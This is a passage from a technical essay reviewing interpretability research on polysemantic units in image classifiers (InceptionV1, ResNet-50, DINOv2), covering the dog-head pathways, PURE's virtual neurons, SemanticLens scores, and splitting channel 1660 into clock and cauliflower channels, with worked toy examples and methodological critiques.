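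A control should therefore measure how much two subcircuits overlap when they ought to be the same. Because a single drawing cannot be divided into two random halves, the control could use fifty drawings of the same arc, with small changes in thickness, contrast and position, and prune one subcircuit on each half of 25. If those two subcircuits overlap by 0.8, then an overlap below 0.1 between rotations is a large drop. If they overlap by only 0.2, most of the apparent separation comes from the instability of the method.

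The closest equivalent of the terrier control would be to mix arcs at all rotations, divide them at random into two halves, and prune a subcircuit for each half. Both subcircuits should then keep the response at every rotation and share most of their kernels. It would also help to prune one subcircuit for a small arc and another for a large arc at the same rotation. A high overlap between these two would confirm that size does not split the response to arcs.

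I would not expect any of these controls to overturn the split by rotation, though.

The early layers of image networks consist largely of edge and line detectors, each with a preferred orientation. A unit that responds to a shape at every rotation usually has to draw on different detectors for each rotation. The exceptions would be units built from features with no orientation, such as spots of colour. A split by rotation is therefore almost inevitable for most rotation-tolerant units, so it is poor evidence that a unit has more than one meaning.

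### Dog heads facing left and right

A unit for a whole object, which is more complex than a rotated arc, can also split. Olah and colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Across three layers, the network has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, then join in units that respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

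They point out that the network could have learned a simpler unit, one that ignores the arrangement of a head and responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Such a unit would be hard to split by pose, because heads facing left and right contain the same parts. Whether a unit for one concept splits therefore depends on how the network happened to learn the concept.

To see what the two pathways imply for a split, suppose that $l$ and $r$ are the activations of early detectors for left-facing and right-facing features, and that the network computes

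$$L = \max(0,\ l - r), \qquad R = \max(0,\ r - l), \qquad \text{dog head} = L + R.$$

A left-facing head might give $l = 1$ and $r = 0.4$, since the two views share some features. Then $L$ is 0.6, $R$ is 0 and the dog-head unit's activation is 0.6. A right-facing head swaps the values of $l$ and $r$, so the activation is again 0.6.

This small network has six connections, three through $L$ and three through $R$. On a left-facing head, the connections through $R$ have an ActGrad score of zero, because $R$ is off and a small change in its inputs would not turn it on. The left-facing subcircuit is therefore the three connections through $L$. It gives 0.6 for a left-facing head and 0 for a right-facing one. The right-facing subcircuit is the other three connections, so the overlap is 0. By the measures used for terriers and cylinders, this is a perfect split, even though the unit detects only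 dogs' heads.

The mutual inhibition makes the split cleaner. Without it, $L$ would equal $l$ and $R$ would equal $r$, and the complete unit would activate at 1.4 for either head. The left pathway alone would give 1 for a left-facing head and 0.4 for a right-facing one, so it would still respond somewhat to the wrong pose.

In the real circuit, Olah and colleagues note, parts of the head also influence the later detectors directly, without going through either pathway. If a fur detector in the invented network added 0.5 to the dog-head unit for every head, the complete unit would give 1.1, and the left-facing subcircuit would keep the fur connection. That subcircuit would then still give 0.5 for a right-facing head, nearly half the original activation. How well the real unit splits depends on the strength of these direct connections, which they did not report.

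Their evidence for the two pathways comes mostly from reading the weights alongside images that excite each unit. The weights are arranged as the explanation requires. For example, units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. Where the pathways join, the region in which a head excites the final unit extends in a different direction for each pose, so the snouts meet at the same point. Olah and colleagues later showed this final step again, with weights that flip from left to right along with the heads. They also found mirrored pairs of other units in the network's middle layers, including snout detectors and S-curve detectors.

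A pattern this specific is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it shows only that the pathways exist, not how much of the unit's response they account for. Olah and colleagues planned to test the explanation by editing the weights, which would have come close to the pruning test, but the two articles report no such test. Hamblin and colleagues measured the split by rotation, while the split by pose is a prediction from the wiring.

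The explanation of the curve detectors has stronger support. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used their explanation of InceptionV1's curve detectors to build artificial ones, setting the weights by hand. The artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations, which shows that the explanation is sufficient to reproduce the behaviour. Building a dog-head detector by hand would test the explanation of the two pathways in a similar way, but it would take much more work.

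### Parts, poses and unrelated categories

A split alone does not show that a unit is polysemantic, because cutting connections can reveal that the unit responds to several cases but not whether those cases are related. Olah and colleagues call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several different cases, and polysemantic if those cases are also unrelated. The pose-invariant dog-head detector is multifaceted but not polysemantic.

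This also limits the conclusion about conv5:9. Even if terriers and metal cylinders excite it through separate computations, they could be two cases of an unnamed concept, which the network recognises in separate ways and then treats as the same thing. That seems far-fetched because of how the photographs look, and the split gives no further reason to doubt it.

The cases can sometimes be told apart by checking whether the things a unit responds to occur together. The four quarters of a circle usually appear in the same image, and a circle detector benefits from adding their signals. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same place, so a unit that responds to both usually receives only one signal at a time. This test distinguishes parts of an object from unrelated categories, but it doesn't help with poses, because a dog's head can't face left and right at once.

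A head can turn gradually from left to right through intermediate poses, and an arc can rotate one degree at a time, but no such series of ordinary photographs leads from a terrier to a metal cylinder. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to make images of a head from every angle. One could prune a subcircuit at each step and plot the overlap between pairs of subcircuits against the angle between their images. For a single concept that varies continuously, the overlap should fall gradually as the angle grows. This test would be easy to run on conv4:53, though it would not cover concepts that have no intermediate cases.

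There is some evidence that curve orientation is continuous inside a network. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied layers of activations with a method that represents a concept as a small group of directions, so an activation can vary within the group. The more common method, a sparse autoencoder, represents a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, and treats each direction as a separate concept. With the grouped method, the paper found that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from a single continuous curve-shaped structure, or manifold. On this view, subcircuits for arcs at 0° and 90° are two samples from a continuum, and one could extract any number of others between them.

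They also tested both methods on artificial data with known underlying factors, some of them curved shapes such as circles and spheres. The grouped methods recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each factor. The ordinary sparse autoencoder scattered a factor across several directions, and its best match recovered only about 53%. This experiment separates activations, not connections, so it does not directly show what pruning would do. But it does show that a method designed to find separate pieces can find them where there is only one underlying factor.

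Unit 359 in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b is hard to classify as polysemantic or not. It responds to curves in two very different orientations, which the network's other curve detectors keep separate, so one could call it polysemantic. One could also say that it responds to a single concept, "curve", but only in some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the layer and found that the unit separates mainly into three features. Two respond to curves in one orientation each, and the third still responds to both.

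Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This is consistent with the unit combining two separate curve detectors, but the penalty also affects which descriptions the autoencoder learns, so it could account for part of the trend. The unit does not cover the orientations between its two curves, as a circle detector would, and that gap is a better reason to call it polysemantic than the fact that it can be split.

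## Sorting the 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 layer by their inputs

Researchers picked out the units described so far one or two at a time, so those cases provide little evidence of how common splitting is. *PURE*, by a group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, describes a method that requires little enough computation to run on every neuron in a layer. The group applied it to the layer just before the output in three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In ResNet-50 this layer has 2,048 neurons.

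The method assumes the separate-computation account, in which every pure concept has its own subgraph of upstream units and connections, and a polysemantic neuron is one where several subgraphs end. If this is true, images of different concepts should excite the neuron through different upstream units, so sorting the images by those units should also sort them by concept.

### From images to virtual neurons

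For each neuron, the group collected the 100 images from the ImageNet test set that activate it most. For each image, they calculated how much every unit one layer back contributes to the neuron's activation. If $A_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the previous layer and $A_k$ is the activation of the neuron, the contribution is

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}.$$

This is the product used in the ActGrad score, except that *PURE* keeps the sign and treats each image separately. Each image therefore gets a contribution vector, a list with one number for each unit in the previous layer.

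If the neuron only adds up weighted inputs and applies a ReLU, the gradient is the weight $w_i$ whenever the neuron is active. Each input's contribution is then $w_i A_i$, and these add up exactly to the activation minus the constant. If other nonlinear steps come between the two layers, the contributions are approximate.

The last step groups the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It places $k$ centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The researchers call each centre a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron closest to its contribution vector. A virtual neuron is therefore a way of labelling images and doesn't change the network.

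In the earlier three-connection example, the terrier's contribution vector is $(4, 0, 1)$ and the cylinder's is $(0, 4.5, 1)$. Other terriers would have vectors close to the first, so k-means with $k = 2$ should recover the two categories. In the version where both photographs excite only connection 2, the vectors are $(0, 4.5, 0)$ and $(0, 6, 0)$. K-means still returns two clusters, one of weaker and one of stronger responses, although both come from the same computation.

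The method doesn't remove any connections, which is partly an advantage because the contributions describe the intact network rather than a heavily pruned copy. But distinct clusters don't guarantee that the responses can be separated. The earlier unit that combines a shared property with whiskers and headlights has contributions of $(2, 1, 0)$ for a cat and $(2, 0, 1)$ for a car. K-means would sort cats from cars perfectly, even though the unit can be only partly split.

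The clusters also don't distinguish unrelated concepts from different cases of one concept. The invented dog-head unit adds a left-facing and a right-facing pathway. Its contribution vectors for the two poses are $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6)$, so the method would split it into two virtual neurons.

### How many neurons separate clearly

Looking through the images for 2,048 neurons would take a long time, so the group used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for similar pictures. The group cropped each image to the part that matters to the neuron and measured the distances between the embeddings. They then divided each neuron's 100 crops into two clusters and calculated

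$$\rho^{\text{inter}} - \rho^{\text{intra}},$$

where $\rho^{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between crops in different clusters and $\rho^{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between crops in the same cluster. A large difference means that the images form two visually distinct groups.

To survey the whole layer, the group clustered the CLIP embeddings rather than the contribution vectors. The survey therefore counts neurons whose top images look like two kinds of thing, whether or not the neuron detects them separately.

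Images were more alike within clusters for most neurons, and much more alike for "a few hundred of the 2048". *PURE* does not give a threshold for "much". Some improvement is inevitable, because k-means puts similar items together even if they do not form groups. Suppose the embeddings were spread evenly along a line of length 1. K-means would cut the line in the middle, giving an average distance of 1/6 within each half and 1/2 between the halves, a difference of 1/3 even though there are no groups. The survey would be easier to interpret if *PURE* had compared each neuron's score with the score for images that form no groups.

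The group concludes that most neurons are "rather monosemantic", partly because the distance between clusters often fell when they increased $k$ from 2 to as many as 5. But this would also happen if most neurons had two concepts. Suppose a neuron's images show two concepts, 50 images each, with a distance of 1 between images of the same concept and 3 between images of different concepts. With two clusters, one per concept, the average distance between images in different clusters is 3. With four equal clusters, each concept's images are split between two clusters, so a third of the pairs in different clusters show the same concept, and the average drops to about 2.3. The falling distance is evidence that few neurons have as many as five concepts, but it is little help in determining whether most have one or two.

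A random sample of five neurons in the appendix to *PURE* also fits poorly with the conclusion that a few hundred of the layer's neurons are polysemantic. *PURE* describes two of the five as monosemantic and three as polysemantic. If only 300 of the 2,048 neurons were polysemantic, a random five would include three or more about 2.5% of the time. Five neurons are too few to estimate a proportion, but *PURE* may have used a looser standard for individual neurons than for the distribution. "A few hundred" is probably best read as the number of neurons whose images fall into two strikingly different groups.

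### Neurons with two concepts, one, or three

Neurons 1506 and 1929 are the main examples of a successful separation, and for these the researchers did cluster the contribution vectors. One neuron's images separate into lipstick and boars, which have little in common. The other's separate into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. This second neuron could well detect a single property, white spots, against two backgrounds. Clustering alone cannot rule this out, because units that respond to the background may also contribute to the neuron.

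Other neurons with high separability include 1381, which responds to printed letters and orcas, and 915, which responds to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. It is hard to think of a property shared by both categories in either pair. These neurons would be good candidates for the pruning test on an ordinary network with no extra training for sparsity.

Neuron 1498 responds to lines and neuron 712 to the structure of coral. The group considers both monosemantic, but the method still divides each into two virtual neurons because $k$ was set to 2. Anyone using the virtual neurons therefore has to decide separately which splits to keep.

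Neurons 141 and 1177 have the opposite problem. Each appears to respond to three concepts, so with two clusters at least one cluster has to mix concepts, which lowers the neuron's separability score. With the distances from the earlier example, a neuron with two equally common concepts scores $3 - 1 = 2$. With three, one cluster contains two of the concepts, so the average distance within clusters rises to 1.8 and the score falls to 1.2. The survey may therefore have missed some of the most polysemantic neurons in the layer.

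### Sorting by the whole layer's activations

The main alternative is to group a neuron's images by the activations of every neuron in its layer, as O'Mahony and colleagues did for Inception V3. They merged the most similar images, then the most similar groups, until the remaining groups were further apart than a chosen threshold. They then ran k-means with as many clusters as there were groups left. Finally, they removed outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images. For neuron 35, which responds to apples and sports scenes, this step removed three images with a net-like pattern.

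From each remaining cluster they calculated a concept vector. If $\bar\phi$ is the average of the layer's activations over the images in the cluster, the concept vector is

$$v = \frac{\bar\phi}{\lVert \bar\phi \rVert}.$$

Each direction in the layer's activation space combines many neurons in different proportions. Neuron 35 gives one direction for apples and another for sports. These directions are more meaningful than the neuron they replace, but they do not show how the neuron itself computes its response.

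O'Mahony and colleagues report that the images project much more strongly onto their concept vector than onto the original neuron. This is true by construction, because the average projection onto a unit vector $u$ is $\bar\phi \cdot u$, which is largest when $u$ points along $\bar\phi$. Their test with people is more informative. They took concepts from the first eight neurons, to avoid choosing flattering examples, and asked eight participants to find the image that did not belong with the others. All the answers were correct.

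*PURE* compared the two ways of sorting images, using k-means with the same number of clusters for both. It reports that the contribution vectors gave more distinct clusters in all three ResNets, as measured with CLIP. In ResNet-101, they did almost as well as clusters based on DINOv2, another general-purpose image model.

The likely reason is that contributions are less sensitive to parts of the image that don't affect the neuron. For example, some of the photographs for a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon also contain aeroplanes or boats, which greatly change the layer's activations but have little effect on the contributions to this neuron. However, CLIP received only crops of the part that affected the neuron, while the activations came from full photographs. Clustering activations from the same crops would show how much of the advantage comes from ignoring the background.

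Both methods can fail when many of a neuron's top images belong to one ImageNet class. For neuron 614, the photographs of lacewings (a kind of insect) are so similar that they form one cluster, and all the other images fall into the second.

O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed, whereas the Berlin group thought most neurons were monosemantic. The networks may really differ, but the two groups also used different standards, and the count for Inception V3 depends on the chosen distance threshold.

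### Dogs' ears and toy windmills

Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 responds strongly to dogs and to toy windmills. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate clusters, so the neuron looks polysemantic by the survey's measure. The Berlin group suspects that it detects triangular shapes, which appear in both the windmills and the dogs' ears. *PURE* lists it among the neurons whose contribution vectors give a different grouping from CLIP.

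If they are right, neuron 271 fits the shared-property account much better than conv5:9 does. Another neuron, 1032, seems to respond to lines that spread out from a centre, and CLIP again tends to sort its images by the kind of object they show. Later work from the same group, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), describes a mop-like concept that ResNet-50 uses to recognise both mops and Komondors, a dog breed with a white, mop-like coat. A unit for this concept could look polysemantic to someone who sorted its images into dogs and household objects.

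The evidence for neuron 271 is weaker than it may seem, because the method looks only one layer back. Suppose the network has a detector $e$ for dogs' ears and a separate detector $m$ for windmills, and both feed a unit in the next layer:

$$u = \max(0,\ e + m), \qquad \text{neuron} = \max(0,\ 2u).$$

A dog with $e = 1$ gives a contribution of 2 from $u$, and so does a windmill with $m = 1$. The network detects them separately, but their signals have already merged in $u$, so their contribution vectors are identical. Finding the separate detectors would require tracing the contributions back another layer. *PURE* mentions clustering on full circuits as future work.

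K-means may also have split the contribution vectors by a larger difference, such as image colour, and missed a smaller one between dogs and windmills. One could check this by comparing the average distance between a dog's vector and a windmill's with the average distance between two vectors from the same category. If the neuron responds to both dogs and windmills as triangles, these distances should be about the same.

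A test of the triangle explanation should begin with other triangles. If the explanation is right, pennants, slices of pizza and plain drawn triangles should activate the neuron, and dogs with floppy ears should activate it less. Gupta and Kumar's method could test this within ordinary photographs. They replaced the patch that most activated a ResNet-50 channel with another patch and measured the change in activation. Patches that matched one of the channel's clusters raised the activation more than random patches did. For neuron 271, pasting a slice of pizza over a dog's ear would distinguish between the two accounts, but pasting part of a windmill there would not, because both accounts predict a strong response to it.

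Even a strong response to pizza would not show that a single computation produces the neuron's responses to both dogs and windmills, because the neuron could detect triangles and also receive a separate signal for dogs' faces. The next step would be the pruning test that Hamblin and colleagues used on conv5:9. One could extract a subcircuit using only drawn triangles, then measure its response to dogs and windmills. If the subcircuit still responded to both when few kernels remained, a single computation would account for both responses.

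Another test would be to extract a subcircuit using the dog images and run it on the windmill images, and vice versa. If the triangle explanation is right, each subcircuit should preserve the neuron's responses to both categories, and the two subcircuits should overlap about as much as subcircuits extracted from two random halves of the mixed images.

The images would need to be matched, however. Pointed ears mostly point upwards, while the triangles in a windmill point in many directions. If neuron 271 combines separate detectors for each direction, as the circle detector conv4:53 seems to, then a subcircuit for ears might not detect triangles that point sideways. The neuron would then split even though it detects only triangles. Cropping each windmill image to a single triangle and rotating it to point upwards would avoid this. With matched images, a failure to split would support the triangle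 explanation, particularly if the same procedure still separated neuron 1381's responses to letters and orcas. A successful split would be harder to interpret, because fur and plastic also differ in texture.

There appears to be no published test of this kind on neuron 271. The case still shows that CLIP cannot be used to determine whether a neuron has one function or several, because CLIP was trained to represent images in general and has no access to the neuron's computation. CLIP can also err in the opposite direction, by grouping images that the network processes differently. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of zebras and striped boarfish are similar in meaning but may have very different functions in a network that has to tell the two animals apart. *PURE* raises the question of whether to separate images that look different or images that the model processes differently.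 Only the second difference matters for finding subcircuits.

### Polysemanticity scores for whole networks

SemanticLens, the set of tools that Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes a new polysemanticity score. It divides the embeddings of a neuron's top images into two clusters and adds up the embeddings in each to get $c_1$ and $c_2$. The score is then

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos(c_1, c_2),$$

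where the cosine is 1 if the two totals point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The definition allows more clusters, but the experiments always use two, so neurons with three concepts remain a problem.

To test whether the score matches human judgement, Dreyer and colleagues showed crowd workers 20 image patches for a neuron and asked whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The score correlated with their answers at above 0.74. It did better than a measure of how much clustering increases the similarity of the images, which is close to the approach in *PURE*. The study supports using the score to measure how polysemantic a neuron looks to people, but it doesn't establish whether those people would have noticed the triangles in neuron 271.

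The results compare average scores between networks, so they do not show what proportion of neurons are polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues report more polysemanticity in narrow networks such as ResNet-18, and attribute this to the networks having too few neurons for all the concepts. They also report more in vision transformers, a newer type of image network, than in ResNets. *PURE* had tentatively suggested that wider layers are more polysemantic, because clustering improved the images less in ResNet-34, with 512 neurons in the layer, than in ResNet-101. The two papers used different measures and image models, so it is unclear whether wider layers have fewer polysemantic neurons.

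For networks trained on a small part of ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues report an average polysemanticity score of 89.3% for ResNet-50 and 91.5% for ResNet-34. These averages do not mean that nine neurons in ten are polysemantic. Penalising activations during training reduced the score to 67.0% in ResNet-34 but only to 87.7% in ResNet-50. Hamblin and colleagues penalised weights instead, so this result does not apply directly to their sparse AlexNet. It does show that training for sparsity can change how separable a layer looks, and that the size of the effect varies a lot between networks.

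The choice of layer may also matter, because Gupta and Kumar found higher polysemanticity scores in the last stage of ResNet-50 than in the stage before it. If the same is true of the network in *PURE*, the paper surveyed a part of it where polysemantic neurons are unusually common. But Gupta and Kumar's index gives higher scores to clusters that match ImageNet's class labels, and the last stage is the closest to the output that predicts those labels. Some of the increase may therefore come from neurons becoming more class-specific rather than responding to more concepts.

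## A channel that responds to digital clocks and to cauliflower

The clustering in *PURE* leaves a neuron's connections in place. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead rebuilt part of a ResNet-50 in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replacing one channel with several new ones. They worked on the last convolutional layer of the standard pretrained network, with no extra training for sparsity. Their main example is channel 1660, which responds strongly to photographs from two ImageNet classes, "digital clock" and "cauliflower".

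### Finding channels that matter to two classes

Hesse and colleagues started from the network's output, rather than from the image patches that excite a filter most, as Hamblin and colleagues did. For each photograph, they calculated how much every channel in the layer contributes to the score for the photograph's class, again multiplying activation by gradient, and divided this by the total for all the channels. They call a channel relevant to a class if its share is above 3% on more than 75% of the class's training photographs. This is a demanding standard, because the layer has 2,048 channels and the average share is therefore about 0.05%, roughly one-sixtieth of the 3% threshold.

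Any channel relevant to two or more classes is a candidate. Many candidates will just detect a feature that the classes share. For example, a channel that detects dog fur could be relevant to several breeds.

The rule depends on class labels, so it can miss concepts that don't correspond to a class. Printed letters, for example, appear in photographs of many classes, so the neuron for letters and orcas in *PURE* might not matter enough to any one class to qualify. Hesse and colleagues expect their method to work better in later layers, where concepts are closer to the classes.

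### Gamma-polysemanticity

To tell a shared concept from two different ones, Hesse and colleagues looked one layer back. For each photograph $x$ of a class $t$, they calculated the channel's contribution vector $R(x)$, then averaged these vectors over the $|X_t|$ training photographs in the class:

$$\bar R^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x \in X_t} R(x).$$

A channel relevant to classes 1 and 2 is $\gamma$-polysemantic if the two averages point in sufficiently different directions:

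$$\cos\big(\bar R^{(1)}, \bar R^{(2)}\big) = \frac{\bar R^{(1)} \cdot \bar R^{(2)}}{\lVert \bar R^{(1)} \rVert\, \lVert \bar R^{(2)} \rVert} < \gamma.$$

The threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5. The earlier three-connection unit has contributions of $(4, 0, 1)$ for the terrier and $(0, 4.5, 1)$ for the cylinder. Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are about 4.12 and 4.61, so their cosine is about 0.05 and the unit easily qualifies. Channel 1660 only just qualifies, with a cosine of 0.47.

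With a cosine of 0.47, the two concepts can share much of their input. Suppose a unit has one shared connection that contributes $s$ to the response to each concept, and one further connection for each concept that contributes 1. The vectors are $(s, 1, 0)$ and $(s, 0, 1)$, with a cosine of $s^2/(s^2+1)$. When $s = 1$, the cosine is 0.5 and half of each response comes from the shared connection. A real channel has hundreds of inputs, so the relation between the cosine and the shared part of the response is looser, but two separate sets of inputs would give a cosine of 0, well below 0.47.

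Hesse and colleagues chose the threshold by hand, with help from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For every pair of classes that share a relevant channel, they plotted the WordNet similarity of the class names against the cosine. Almost all the pairs with a cosine below 0.5 had names with very different meanings. WordNet contains no information about the network, so this is a useful check. It suggests that the threshold seldom picks out two cases of one concept, such as two breeds of dog that the channel recognises in different ways.

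### Three channels in place of one

Hesse and colleagues then copied the layer and inserted the copy just before the original. In the copy, three new channels replace channel 1660, and every other channel passes its activation on unchanged. Each new channel starts with the weights that fed channel 1660 and then loses some of them.

The first new channel is for clocks. It loses its connection from input $i$ if that input contributes sufficiently more on cauliflower photographs than on clock photographs:

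$$\rho\, \bar R_i^{\text{cauliflower}} > \bar R_i^{\text{clock}},$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. For positive contributions, a smaller $\rho$ demands a larger difference before the connection goes. The second new channel, for cauliflower, follows the same rule with the classes exchanged.

Both new channels keep the connections that neither rule removes, so adding their activations would count those connections twice. The third channel, called the residual, has only these shared connections. It feeds into the original channel with a weight of $-1$, which subtracts the duplicate.

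In the three-connection unit with $\rho = 0.5$, the terrier channel keeps connections 1 and 3, the cylinder channel keeps 2 and 3, and the residual keeps only 3. On the terrier photograph, the three activations are 5, 1 and 1, and $5 + 1 - 1$ gives the original 5. On the cylinder photograph, the activations are 1, 5.5 and 1, and $1 + 5.5 - 1$ gives the original 5.5.

The experiment changes only the last set of connections, whereas heavily pruning a circuit also removes earlier ones. The experiment therefore can't show where in the network the clock and cauliflower signals first separate.

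### Clocks without cauliflower

Hesse and colleagues tested the new channels on photographs they had not used to build them. On digital clocks, the first channel's activations were distributed much like the original channel's, while the second channel was mostly inactive. On cauliflower, the reverse was true.

Because the new channels are part of the network, researchers can also generate images that excite each of them, which the virtual neurons in *PURE* do not directly allow. The image for the original channel mixes pieces of digital clocks with cauliflower patterns. The images for the new channels mostly show one or the other, although some cauliflower is still faintly visible in the clock channel's image. Hesse and colleagues suspect this is because the two channels still share some connections.

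They repeated the procedure on every channel in the layer that met the definition. The table gives the average activation of the new channels as a percentage of the original channel's activation. The last column is the sum of the two new channels minus the residual, which should equal 100%.

| Photographs | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% | 105% |
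| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% | 104% |

On average, each new channel responds to its own class at least as strongly as the original channel does, and slightly negatively to the other class. This result is broader than success on two filters in an unusually sparse AlexNet.

The paper's text swaps the table's two negative values, giving −9% for the first channel on the second class and −21% for the second channel on the first class. The sums would then be 93% and 116%. The table's sums are closer to 100%, so the table is probably right.

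The averages leave out photographs on which the original channel's share is 3% or less, which is reasonable because a percentage of a very small activation means little. A bigger limitation is that positive and negative values can cancel. Two channels with responses of 30% and −48% to the other class would also average −9%, and Hesse and colleagues do not report how much the channels vary.

### Why removing connections can raise an activation

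The rule for cutting connections compares signed contributions, so it removes inputs from the clock channel that strongly suppress the response to clocks. Without them, the clock channel can respond more strongly than the original channel did.

Suppose the three-connection unit had a fourth input that contributes $-2$ on the terrier and 0 on the cylinder. The original activation on the terrier would then be 3. With $\rho = 0.5$, the terrier channel loses this inhibitory connection, because its contribution is greater on the cylinder than on the terrier. The terrier channel's activation on the terrier is then 5, or 167% of the original. The cylinder channel keeps the connection, so its activation on the terrier is $1 - 2 = -1$, or −33% of the original. Dividing the connections this way probably explains the values above 100% and the negative values in the real network.

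It may also explain why the sums in the table are slightly too high, by more than rounding error. Suppose an input contributes $-1$ on both classes. With $\rho = 0.5$, both new channels drop it, because $-0.5$ is greater than $-1$. The residual seems to drop it too, since it drops every connection that the rule ties to either class. The rebuilt network then lacks this inhibition, and the total is too high on both classes. Hesse and colleagues say that their method does not affect the network's output, but they report no accuracy for the rebuilt network to confirm this. *DUNE*, a later label-free method from an overlapping group of researchers, avoids the problem by dividing each weight into parts that add up to the original.

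### A clean split with mostly shared inputs

Inhibition also makes the percentages harder to interpret. For example, a hypothetical unit could have eight connections, none of which excites it for only one class.

| Connections | Contribution on clock | Contribution on cauliflower | Channel that keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 each | 2 each | Clock |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 2 each | 3 each | Cauliflower |
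| 7 | −6 | 0 | Cauliflower |
| 8 | 0 | −6 | Clock |

The complete unit has an activation of 9 on each photograph. The cosine between the two vectors is $36/75$, or 0.48, so the unit is $\gamma$-polysemantic. With $\rho = 0.8$, the clock channel gets connections 1, 2, 3 and 8. Its activation is 9 on the clock and $6 - 6 = 0$ on the cauliflower. The cauliflower channel does the reverse, and the residual has no connections, so the split is perfect by the experiment's measures.

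All six excitatory inputs respond to both photographs, and each input's smaller contribution is at least two-thirds of its larger one. The clock channel stays inactive on cauliflower only because an inhibitory input cancels the remaining excitation. It would be misleading to say that the unit has separate sets of detectors for clocks and cauliflower.

The choice of $\rho$ makes this outcome more likely. Hesse and colleagues set it automatically for each channel, using the training photographs, to maximise how much more strongly each new channel responds to its own class than the other new channel does. For the invented unit, any value below two-thirds would leave the six excitatory connections in both channels and separate the responses poorly, so the procedure would choose a higher value. Adjusting only $\rho$ is much less flexible than learning masks, as Anand and colleagues did, and the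 tests on new photographs guard against simple overfitting, but those tests do not guard against cancellation.

Nothing suggests that channel 1660 works like the invented unit. But a residual near zero does not show that the two classes share few inputs, because a high $\rho$ assigns an input to one channel even when that input contributes almost equally to both. Reporting excitation and inhibition separately for each new channel would settle the question. If the clock channel receives hardly any excitation from cauliflower photographs, the two responses have different sources.

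### A definition that selects separable channels

Even if every one of these splits were correct, they would be weak evidence that polysemantic channels in general can be split. Under the definition, a channel is polysemantic only if its inputs differ between the two classes, and the method then separates the classes by those inputs. A channel that responds to unrelated things through the same inputs would be a good counterexample, but its cosine is high, so the definition excludes it.

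Neuron 271 in *PURE* may detect triangles in both dogs and toy windmills. If so, Hesse and colleagues would treat it as having one concept, but it could still be polysemantic by the measure that Dreyer and colleagues use, which ignores a neuron's inputs. With that measure, researchers could find that a polysemantic neuron has only one set of inputs. The definition of $\gamma$-polysemanticity rules this out in advance.

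The definition does not quite guarantee that a split will succeed. The unit with contributions of $(s, 1, 0)$ and $(s, 0, 1)$ qualifies when $s = 0.9$, but each of its new channels would keep 47% of the response to the other concept. The averages suggest that few of the real channels behave like this, so the experiment adds information about how completely the selected channels separate.

The definition is a sensible way to choose where to apply the method. Hesse and colleagues present the method as one for "a specific kind of polysemantic channel" and say that it is "not directly applicable to other forms of polysemanticity". The circularity matters only if someone uses the results to answer whether every polysemantic unit can be split into one subcircuit per category.

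That question depends on how many candidates fail the threshold, which Hesse and colleagues do not report. They also don't say how many candidates there were or how many channels the averages cover. Their comparison with WordNet establishes that class pairs with a low cosine are nearly always unrelated in meaning, but answering the question requires knowing how often unrelated pairs have a low cosine. Suppose 100 pairs fell below the threshold, 98 of them unrelated, while another 900 unrelated pairs lay above it. Pairs below the threshold would nearly always be unrelated, yet fewer than 10% of the unrelated pairs would meet the definition.

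The data behind their plot would be enough to calculate the real proportion, but the result would need careful interpretation. Classes with unrelated names can look alike in photographs, as the Komondor and the mop do. A high cosine could also mean that two separate signals merged before they reached the previous layer. Someone would have to check the unrelated pairs above the threshold one by one. The channels with those pairs are the most likely to include a polysemantic unit that does not split.

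## Splitting every unit of a layer without changing the network

Hesse and colleagues used class labels to find their channels and left out any channel whose inputs were too similar for both classes. *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels and can process every unit in a layer. The method, DUNE (ELUDe in another version of the paper), sorts a unit's strongest activations into groups, divides the unit's weights among subunits, one per group, and adds the subunits' outputs, so the network's output stays the same.

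Most of the tests use DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and calculates for each one a separate list of activations, called a token. In the last layer, 768 units each receive input from 3,072 units in the layer before.

### How DUNE divides the weights

DUNE starts by collecting the tokens that most activate a unit. For the main experiment, Bağcı and colleagues took two random tokens from every ImageNet training photograph, about 2.6 million in total, and kept the 400,000 highest activations for each unit, or roughly the top 16%. This is a much wider range than the 300 patches or 100 images per unit in the earlier studies. Lower activations are worth including because *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small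 percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its lower activations are often very different.

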